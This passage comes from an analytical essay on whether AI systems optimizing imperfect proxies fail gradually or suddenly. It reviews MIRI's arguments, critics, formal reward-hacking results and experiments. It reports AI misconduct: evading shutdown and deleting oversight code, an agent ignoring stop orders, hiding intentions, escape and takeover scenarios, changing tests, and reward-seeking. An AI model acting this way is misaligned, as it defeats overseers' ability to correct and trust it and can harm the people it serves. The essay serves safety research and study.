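An example with invented numbers shows what else a sudden failure requires. Suppose a system always carries out the available plan with the highest proxy score, and write each plan as (proxy score, true value). A weak system can carry out only (5, 5). A slightly stronger one can also carry out (6, 4). The only other plan, (100, −80), requires much greater capability. As the system improves, true value falls from 5 to 4, stays there for a long time, and then falls to −80 in one step.

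We can now add six plans to the gap: (7, 2), (8, −1), (12, −6), (20, −14), (35, −27) and (60, −48). Each becomes available at the next level of capability. The system still follows the same rule, but the results are quite different.

| Capability level | True value with three plans | True value with nine plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | −6 |
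| 6 | 4 | −14 |
| 7 | 4 | −27 |
| 8 | 4 | −48 |
| 9 | −80 | −80 |

Both systems end up at −80. With nine plans, the first result that is worse than having no AI is worse by only 1, and people have several more levels in which to react. With three plans, the first harmful result is also the worst one, and the only earlier sign is a drop from 5 to 4 that most people would attribute to chance. The target is equally bad in both cases, so the speed of the failure depends on which plans lie in between. A company that skips from a level 2 system to a level 9 one would still see a sudden fall, even with nine plans.

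The spacing also affects how well patches work. With only three plans, people get almost no warning, but forbidding (100, −80) would be enough if anyone thought of it, because the system would go back to (6, 4), which is fine. With nine plans, people get plenty of warning, but the problem keeps coming back, because the system chooses (60, −48) when they forbid (100, −80).

The most worrying version of Yudkowsky's argument requires both a gap, with few plans between the ordinary ones and the disastrous ones, and a great many disastrous plans beyond it. The two are compatible. The reason Arbital gives to expect many disastrous plans is that a wider space of plans contains more extremes than anyone can see from inside a narrow one. I found no comparable reason in either article to expect the gap.

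The smile fable has no such gap. Tickling is a mild early failure that clearly foreshadows the later ones, and Arbital allows that the programmers might notice it and merely think it was cute. The AI's interest in heroin would have been a much clearer warning, but the AI hides it, which makes the failure look sudden. Without the concealment, the fable would describe a failure that worsens gradually.

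### Do the premises hold?

The argument for a sudden and permanent failure assumes that the system maximizes something, that its target omits things people value, that its options expand greatly all at once, and that nobody can stop it. These assumptions are fairly independent, and some have much better evidence than others.

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* argues that capable systems will pursue goals persistently because difficult long-term work requires it. A system that gives up whenever something interferes with its plan can't finish a large engineering project. Companies want systems that can finish such projects, so they will build persistent ones. This seems right, but a system can be persistent without being a maximizer, just as a good builder works around bad weather and late deliveries to finish a house and then stops building.

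Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted the piece, he added newer evidence against his own view. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When it told them that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, about 74% of their judgements were positive. When it told them that a positive judgement would lead to the punishment, only 3% were. The models were evidently responding to consequences as well as to the quality of the work. This is some evidence that they have preferences, but having preferences is far from pursuing a single quantity to its limit.

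Yudkowsky supports the assumption about omissions with two further claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly capable system can have almost any goal, so greater intelligence doesn't automatically make it care what people meant. The other is that human values are complex. If they were simple, someone could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring plan would be the one people really wanted.

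He sees three possible ways to avoid this failure. Developers could build a system whose goals cover everything people care about, one that optimizes only to a limited degree at every stage, or one that avoids large effects on the world. None was available when he wrote in 2016. The third would also miss some cases, because a plan can meet a goal in a strange way without having a large effect.

A target such as a count of smiles omits almost everything that people care about, while their actual current preferences omit far less. Nobody now wants a flooded workshop or a galaxy of tiny faces, so a system that really followed those preferences would reject both.

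An AI that faithfully served people's present wants would be less likely to fail as the Outcome Pump does, but two gaps would remain. People have no settled preferences about things they have never imagined, and a capable system might be able to change what they want. The AI could still fail abruptly if it suddenly gained a powerful new way to change those wants, as with heroin in the fable.

Whether options increase in a large jump depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a 2026 statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI described a real risk that capability will advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, that it may very soon meet its own definition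 of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

Estimates of the acceleration vary. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill guessed that fully automating AI research would compress three to five years of progress into one. He put the probability of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20%. Even under his central guess, systems one year apart would differ as much as systems three to five years apart do now, and a developer could easily skip a few rows of the table.

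A system's options can also expand suddenly while its capability rises smoothly. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares said that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. In his view, the danger starts when they would no longer fail.

The earlier example shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose the (100, −80) plan can fail, and scores 0 when it does. A system that maximizes its expected score will switch to it from the (6, 4) plan once its chance of success exceeds 6%, because 6% of 100 is 6. A gradual rise in the system's chance of success therefore causes a sudden change in its behaviour.

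At 6%, however, most attempts would fail, and people would probably see several failures before a success. If the system also lost 100 points for a failed attempt, because people would shut it down, it would wait until its chance of success passed 53%. So the better people are at punishing failed attempts, the more likely the first attempt is to succeed.

The assumption that nobody can stop the system affects how permanent the failure is more than how fast it comes. If people can switch the system off and repair the damage, a sudden failure is like the deleted folder with a backup. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, but its makers, meaning to keep the owner happy, have told it to avoid any future in which someone presses the button. As the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. In an Arbital example, programmers install code that suspends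 an AI when it has a certain kind of bad thought. This works well until a more advanced version of the AI deletes the code because the code can only lower its score.

So far, people have mostly been able to stop AI systems that misbehave. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. It ignored her repeated instructions to stop, but she was still able to shut it off. Larger systems may be harder to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI runs across many machines, so it can't be stopped by unplugging just one, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. MIRI expects agents to become self-sufficient soon, which would make trying to unplug them ineffective.

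People also have to notice that they need to stop a system. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, OpenAI models were loose on the internet for several days in 2026 before the company realized, though the damage was limited.

### Language models already understand what people mean

The fable of the smiles may seem dated now that chatbots can explain the difference between a smile and happiness. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they are first trained on. Anthropic's constitution for Claude depends on this, because written principles can guide a model only if it already understands words like "helpful" and "harmless". A developer who can refer to ideas the model already has doesn't need to define human values from scratch.

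Yudkowsky argues, as he did to Hibbard about the smiley faces, that a system can understand a wish without wanting to fulfil it. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people misrepresented it as predicting that a superintelligence would not understand human values. His point was that human values are complicated, which makes it hard to get an AI to want the right things. MIRI similarly argues in *The Problem* that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. There are many human parallels, such as a salesman who knows which pension would suit a customer but sells him a different one.

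This reply is right that understanding isn't sufficient, but understanding should still help. Training has to connect a model's behaviour to its idea of what people mean, which should be easier when the model already has that idea. It is harder to predict whether the connection would hold in situations unlike those in training.

MIRI expects that an AI's goals would stop leading to good results once it had more options, and compares AI training with human evolution. People evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they learned to make junk food. But junk food spread over decades and in full view, so the example supports MIRI's account of the cause better than it supports the claim that the failure would be sudden.

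Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, but that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. This evidence is fairly encouraging, but less so than it looks, because Yudkowsky's theory also predicts good behaviour below the threshold.

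Even a model that understood people perfectly and cared about what they meant could still grant wishes that they would come to regret.

### MIRI's position and its critics

MIRI has moved somewhat away from the story of an AI that takes wishes too literally. *The Problem* still warns that many goals are safe at low capability but dangerous when a sufficiently capable AI pursues them to the limit. But it treats getting a chosen goal into a superintelligent AI at all as the more basic difficulty, and MIRI considers developers extremely far from being able to "make wishes" in this sense. It expects training to produce unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal. On this view, developers would need considerable technical progress before they could build an AI that abruptly ruined the world by giving people just what they asked for.

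In a 2025 conversation quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), by MIRI researcher Max Harms, Yudkowsky said he used to worry about near misses, such as an AI that cared about love and happiness but not music. He now thinks the technology is too crude to get that close. He thinks parts of the goal may come out roughly right on the training examples, but whatever maximizes them elsewhere will be very different from what the developers hoped for. This is still a context disaster, though the faulty goal comes from training instead of a badly worded wish.

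In 2025, MIRI's leadership put the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments take aggressive action soon. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and it wants development to stop until alignment is solved. Other people who take the danger seriously give much lower figures. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10% and says the company has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. On a podcast, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition.

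The best criticism is of the claim that people get only one try, which Yudkowsky and Soares make in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, who is worried about superintelligence herself, reviewed the book for Asterisk magazine in *More Was Possible*. She argues that the claim depends on the first dangerous system being so unlike earlier ones that studying them teaches nothing, and that Yudkowsky and Soares never defend this assumption. If progress is continuous, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent a good while in between.

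Harms replied that the argument doesn't depend on sudden progress. He compared the situation to an asteroid spotted late. Earlier space missions would be useful experience, but there would still be only one chance to deflect it, because a miss would kill everyone. He thinks work on today's models is likewise relevant but insufficient, and that a failed takeover attempt by a weaker AI may teach people something but doesn't give them experience with one strong enough to succeed.

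Collier replied in the discussion below his post, withdrawing some of her wording about fast progress but keeping her main point. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night and works out how to escape its developers. Collier wrote that the authors need to explain why such a break is likely if Sable is radically new. If it is only a stronger version of models people have already studied, it is unclear why the lessons from those models should be useless. She also doubts that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world. Biological engineering, for example, may require slow experiments that no amount of thinking can replace, so a wide range of systems may outperform human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity.

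A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* similarly argued that a three-year period with AIs near human level would make it far more complicated to judge whether a takeover is likely. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work people might do, including with the help of advanced AI, would be insufficient. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence could count against the book's case.

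Harms is right that people could not repeat a test that killed them, however slowly they approached it. That makes the danger serious, but a probability above 90% also requires that people learn too little from earlier tests, and Collier's argument is stronger on this point. The systems she describes, which outperform experts but can't defeat humanity, correspond to the middle rows of the table. If developers pass through those rows one at a time, they will see harmful results while they can still respond. But forbidding each bad plan as it appears would not be enough, because the target that produced it would still be there at level 9.

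## When does optimizing an imperfect target do gradual harm, and when abrupt harm?

Most targets could do harm if a system had enough ways to pursue them. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises the proxy ever lowers true value. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom gives an unhackable proxy, but if the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner gets 1 instead of 2.

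The two-room proxy is safe only because the robot has so few options. If the robot could also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, doing so would score 0.5 on the proxy and always cleaning the kitchen would score 0, although the kitchen is worth twice as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that once a system can mix its actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as true value does, or if either the proxy or true value assigns all behaviour the same value.

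The paper describes its definition as conservative, because a single bad pair of behaviours makes a proxy hackable even if no real system would ever move from one to the other. The result therefore shows that almost any proxy could lead to a decline, but not how large or steep that decline would be.

### What the target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies targets that omit something people value. In its model, people care about several attributes and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot keeps raising a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the robot can always raise the proxy a little more by lowering that attribute further.

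An invented example shows what the decline can look like. An assistant divides someone's ten spare hours a week between an evening course (a hours) and friends (b hours). The true value of the week is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The assistant's proxy for this value is progress on the course, √a.

| Course (a) | Friends (b) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
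| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving the first four hours causes a total loss of 0.47, while moving the last hour causes a loss of 0.84. The proxy rises at every step and doesn't reflect this difference.

The change looks even more sudden if the week starts with one hour for the course and nine for friends. True value starts at 4.00, rises to 4.47 at five hours each, and returns to 4.00 when one hour for friends is left. The person is no worse off than at the start until the assistant moves the ninth and last hour. The drop is steep because of diminishing returns. If the true value were a + 2b, every hour moved would lower it by exactly 1, and the loss would be steady.

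The worst result in this case is still 3.16, which is not disastrous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that outcomes can become arbitrarily bad under two further conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. Time with friends can't fall below zero hours, which a person can tolerate for a while. The same formula would badly understate the harm if b were drinking water.

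Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy. True value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Any other pair would also eventually lead to a loss.

The theorem describes where optimization ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. An assistant could move one hour a year or all of them overnight.

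### Changing the target along the way

The same paper contains the best formal case for correction. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions these checks are useless, because the robot might destroy an attribute the proxy omits for a negligible gain before the first check, so the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately.

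They therefore assume that the robot is efficient: it reduces unmentioned attributes only when doing so lets it increase the proxy. The person builds the proxy from the attributes where a small amount of extra resources would currently do the most good. Small changes that increase this proxy also increase true value. If the next check always comes before the robot has gone too far, true value keeps rising until extra resources would do as much good for the most important omitted attributes as for the included ones.

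In the ten-hour case, someone who starts with one hour for the course would reasonably ask for more. If she checks after each hour the assistant moves, she will stop it when the course and her friends get five hours each. If she checks only after it has moved nine, she will find she has no time left for friends.

So the robot must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must leave them able to change its target. This supports the optimism about gradual failure, but only if people also know at every check what matters most to them. They may not know this when they make a wish they later regret, and someone who enjoys how things are going would keep choosing the same proxy each time.

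Another approach is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this prevents over-optimization, and that combining it with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome. However, they expect it to be hard to build a robot that avoids affecting a large and unknown set of things. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method for repairing a proxy so that the best behaviour under the repaired version is guaranteed to be no worse than a reference policy.

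### When a high score is mostly error

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still be inaccurate. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero and the same spread. An option that scores 6 then has an expected true value of 3, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10. On average, half of a high score is error, but choosing a higher-scoring option still helps.

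*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Here the score becomes less informative among the top options, but their true value keeps rising.

The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more likely than under a normal distribution. If two strangers have an unusually large combined height, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined wealth of ten billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other an ordinary person. Likewise, when the error is heavy-tailed, an option with an enormous score is probably an ordinary option with an enormous error.

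If the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, instead of a normal one, expected true value peaks at about 0.75 for a score near 2.5. It then falls to about 0.35 at a score of 6 and 0.03 at a score of 60.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives options that are no better on average than unselected ones. The paper also shows that a common safeguard, penalizing a language model for drifting from its original behaviour, can fail. With heavy-tailed error, a model can earn an extremely high average score by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing an output that the scoring system wildly overrates. Because these outputs are so rare, the penalty is tiny, and the model is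 no more useful than before.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out how true value changes as people select harder on a proxy, depending on the distribution of the proxy's error. They first assumed that true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, true value rises to a plateau and stays there. With power-law error, which has a heavier tail, it rises and then drops sharply to where it would have been without any selection. With log-normal error, they found a rise, a fall and another rise in numerical calculations, but could not prove this pattern. If true value has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy remains an excellent guide however hard people select on it.

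They also give a rough rule for how selective one can be when errors are heavy-tailed. Even if a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, picking anything narrower than roughly the top half may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%.

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed but nothing else goes wrong, the system loses the gains it had made at the peak. Its users might well notice the loss, but its choices are still no worse on average than random ones. They become worse than random only if the optimization also does some other harm, such as taking resources from whatever the proxy omits.

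The error can also be larger for worse options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail where true value is lower. Selecting on the score then drives expected true value towards minus infinity. Investment funds are a rough analogy. Most honest funds get ratings close to what they deserve, but a fraud can look far better than any honest fund, so an investor who chooses only the highest reported returns will tend to choose frauds.

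Heavier-tailed errors aren't always worse, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which large errors coincide with low true value. In one version, doubling the required score cuts expected true value to a quarter. In another, where the error has a lighter tail, the same change cuts it to a sixteenth. The relationship between error and value can therefore matter as much as the tail. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption seems to fail in practice, so their more reassuring results may not hold there.

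How bad "no worse than random" can be depends on what the system can do. A random option for a chatbot is one of its ordinary answers, which is usually harmless, but a random option for a system that can rearrange the physical world could be far worse than doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes these two levels of harm. Baseline value is what people would get with no AI at all, including the benefits of everything they have already done to improve the world. Orthogonal value is what people would get from a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. It is typically much lower, because an arbitrary arrangement of matter is unlikely to include breathable air. The paper measures how catastrophic a result is by how far it has fallen from baseline value towards orthogonal value. A knocked-over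 vase is a very small fall on this scale. But if a powerful system's score became mostly error, its choices could approach orthogonal value, and what looks like stagnation in the theorem would be a catastrophe.

### Four curves

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n sampling, a simple way to optimize for a proxy. A language model writes n answers, and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. Increasing n optimizes harder for the proxy, here the scoring model's rating, without retraining either model.

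The analysis ranks all possible answers by proxy score and examines how true reward changes at the two ends of the ranking. When the proxy picks the best of n sampled answers, the winner tends to come from higher in the ranking as n grows. A proxy that recognizes bad answers but misjudges the very best ones will therefore help when n is small and do damage when n is large.

| True reward among the lowest scores | True reward among the highest scores | Result as n grows |
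|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | Improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Decline from the start |

Khalaf and colleagues state this for any true reward with a limited range, which is too broad. Let u be an answer's rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let its true reward be u − 0.8u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰. This rises at both ends, so the table predicts steady improvement. But the average true reward under best-of-n is

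n/(n + 1) − 0.8n/(n + 10) + 0.5n/(n + 100),

which is 0.43 for one answer, 0.59 for four, 0.48 for forty and 0.66 for a thousand. The four curves cover every case for best-of-n only if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. Otherwise, someone who checked only the two ends could miss a long dip in the middle.

Best-of-n also limits how sharp a decline can be. The probability that the winner ranks below quantile u is uⁿ, and with twice as many answers it is u²ⁿ. The two probabilities differ by at most 1/4, so each doubling of n can change average true reward by at most a quarter of its whole range. People who double n repeatedly and measure the results each time would see most declines coming. A company that goes from 4 answers to 4,096 in a single update makes ten doublings without measuring the results in between, so it could cause a large decline without warning.

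A quarter of the range is also reassuring only if the range is small. Khalaf and colleagues justify a limited range by noting that people rate on finite scales, such as one to five stars. This is sensible for most chatbot answers, but a one-star rating has to cover both a dull answer and one that causes a death.

Their remedy is an algorithm that finds the peak and stops there. Calibrating it requires answers with known true rewards, or an acceptable substitute such as a stronger scoring model. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge results by how often people would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one. By that standard, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen, but too large an n still leads to reward hacking. They prove that a modified version, which penalizes answers the original model was unlikely to write,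 does not get worse as n grows.

Some failures have no peak in quality at which to stop optimizing. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a system may exploit a flaw in the proxy from the start, or raise its score without changing the quality of its work.

### When the best plan changes all at once

Results under best-of-n decline smoothly because it chooses among random samples. A system that works out the single best plan lacks this protection, so its results can decline abruptly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. It represents each possible way of behaving as a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward as a direction. A system that fully optimizes a reward usually ends up at the corner furthest in that direction.

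A marble on a square tray behaves in much the same way. It rolls to the lowest corner and stays there when the tilt changes slightly, until one more small change sends it to another corner. Similarly, a proxy can drift away from true value for a while without affecting the system's final behaviour. Beyond a critical angle between the two, the system settles on a different behaviour, which may be much worse. A small increase in the proxy's error can cause this sudden change without any increase in capability. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, so developers can prevent even this kind of failure if they stop optimizing early enough.

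*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an especially clear example. An agent can reach a final goal worth a large reward, M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. On the way, it passes through an intermediate goal that has no value in itself. If the proxy rewards the intermediate goal with M/20, the agent maximizes its proxy reward by staying there forever, collecting M/20 at every step, and never reaches the final goal. People make similar mistakes with money. They want it for the sake of other things, but sometimes keep accumulating it until they are too old to enjoy it. A system that faithfully served their present desire for money could help them accumulate it far more effectively.

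### Do people's real preferences fit the assumptions?

Nobody knows which of these cases describes human values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether the worst outcomes for people are more extreme than the best ones, and leave the question open. The answer matters because a proxy that leaves out the extremes will make its largest errors on whichever side has the longer tail. It seems plausible that the bad tail is longer, since a fatal accident takes more from most lives than a very good year adds, but this is only an intuition.

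The theorems also mostly assume that true value stays the same while the system works. El-Mhamdi and Hoang relax this assumption in a small simulation of a recommender whose user gradually comes to want whatever they have already seen. The designers choose among 100,000 versions of the recommender by testing them on a simulated user who is less easily influenced than the real one. The version with the highest test score gets 61,099 in the test but 986 with the real user. The best version for the real user would have scored 56,539 with that user.

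The size of this drop depends heavily on the scoring formula, which gives up to 100,000 points for a single perfect match and about 9,000 for a near miss of 0.01. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider it compelling evidence. The simulation also defines success as matching what the user wants after exposure to the recommendations, so it can detect when users don't get what they want, but not when they regret wanting it.

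Marklund and colleagues assume that people could fully specify their preferences given enough time. This is close to assuming that extrapolation has a single answer, which Yudkowsky's "spread" and "muddle" give reasons to doubt. Sriraman and Block raise a more basic doubt about whether any numerical true reward exists beyond people's comparisons of answers. Without one, it makes little sense to ask whether a loss was steep, because steepness depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on how they rank. Even the ranking may change when people reflect, so applying a theorem about true value to them requires deciding which ranking counts.

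## What have experiments found as systems become more capable?

The mathematics allows for both slow and sudden declines, so researchers have to run experiments to see which occurs. They train a system on a faulty target, or proxy, measure true value separately, and compare the two as the system becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* and found some of the clearest evidence that failure can be sudden.

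### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. Their four simulations covered highway traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane shoots enemies. They wrote nine faulty rewards and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. The largest network was 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulation. They scored every network on the true reward.

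| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
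| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the drop came with a phase transition, a sharp change in the network's behaviour at some size.

In the best-known of these experiments, a network controls a car merging onto a highway, and a standard model of human driving controls the other cars. People want short journeys, but the network is trained to maximize the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there.

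In a hypothetical example, twenty cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and a twenty-first is waiting to merge. If it merges, all twenty-one cars slow to 25. If it never moves, the average speed is 28.6, so staying still scores higher even though its passengers don't reach their destination.

Standing still takes no skill, so a small network could have done it too. The larger networks were apparently better at discovering that it was advantageous. A system's options can therefore grow when it finds a plan it could already carry out.

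Pan and colleagues also increased capability without changing the network's size. They gave a car finer control over its acceleration, gave the COVID-19 policymaker more test results, and trained a Riverraid player for longer. True reward fell in all three cases, though only slightly in the COVID-19 case, and Pan and colleagues do not describe these declines as phase transitions. In Riverraid, the reward that undervalued smooth movement had seemed harmless as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised true reward and then lowered it.

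The evidence for sudden drops also depends on comparing separately trained networks. Pan and colleagues later used 23 networks from the merging case to test detectors. With 23 networks spread over a wide range of sizes, it is hard to tell a sudden drop from a steep but gradual one.

### Could anyone have seen the change coming?

Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the true reward would have given little warning that the proxy was bad. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most of the cases they checked, including ones where training on the proxy did damage. The exception was the merging car rewarded for average speed, where the correlation was negative.

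They also tested automatic detectors, for use when nobody can measure the true reward regularly. Each detector compared the actions an unknown network would take with those a trusted network, already judged acceptable by people, would take in the same situations. It treated a large difference as suspicious. The researchers scored a detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen bad network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

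Three detectors scored between 45% and 89% across five tasks. When a merging car was rewarded for average speed, they scored 53%, 55% and 71%. When the reward measured speed near the merge instead, the detector that had scored 71% scored 57%, and the other two scored 75%. Someone who didn't know how a system would fail therefore wouldn't know which detector to trust.

The test was also fairly easy, because one of the researchers had labelled the networks as acceptable or problematic and left out the ambiguous ones. Even a perfect score would have meant only that the detector could recognize a change in an already trained network, which is much less useful than predicting the change. However, anyone who measured journey times would have noticed the stranded car immediately, and could have corrected the reward before anyone was harmed, because the traffic was simulated.

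### Why language models gave smooth curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a much gentler pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a large scoring model, which they called the gold model. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained proxy scoring models on its choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and graded the results with the gold model.

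They measured how far optimization had moved the language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence between its new and original distributions of answers. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

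Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the benefit. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall smoothly. With best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly with the number of answers. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from selecting by proxy score peaks at 1 with about 150 answers, is still 0.81 with 10,000, and doesn't reach zero until about 24 million. Anyone who checked the gold score occasionally would therefore have plenty of time to stop.

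The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy scoring model, so experiments on small ones were informative about larger ones. When Gao and colleagues optimized a larger language model, it gained less, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. This comparison showed no sign of a capability threshold, though it involved only two model sizes.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the different shapes of their results. Gao and colleagues followed a language model as it moved away from its starting point in small steps, while Pan and colleagues compared networks that had each learned from scratch. A language model can also make an answer slightly longer or more confident, but a car either merges or doesn't, so the best plan changes all at once when waiting starts to score higher than merging. The proxies also had different faults. The scores from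 a model trained on the gold model's choices will differ from the gold model's in many small ways, whereas average speed gives almost no weight to one stranded car. Neither study varied these features separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

Scores can also rise suddenly in language models. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which a revised prompt increased the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The proxy rose with no loss of true value, and this was easy to see because someone had measured both.

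Like the car, today's AI agents face some abrupt choices. An agent that writes software can fix a fault or change the test that reveals it, with few options in between.

### How reward-seeking grows during training

Developers now train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade automatically, such as coding. A model may learn to do these tasks well or to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

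Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts which implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, but that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that implied the reverse. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

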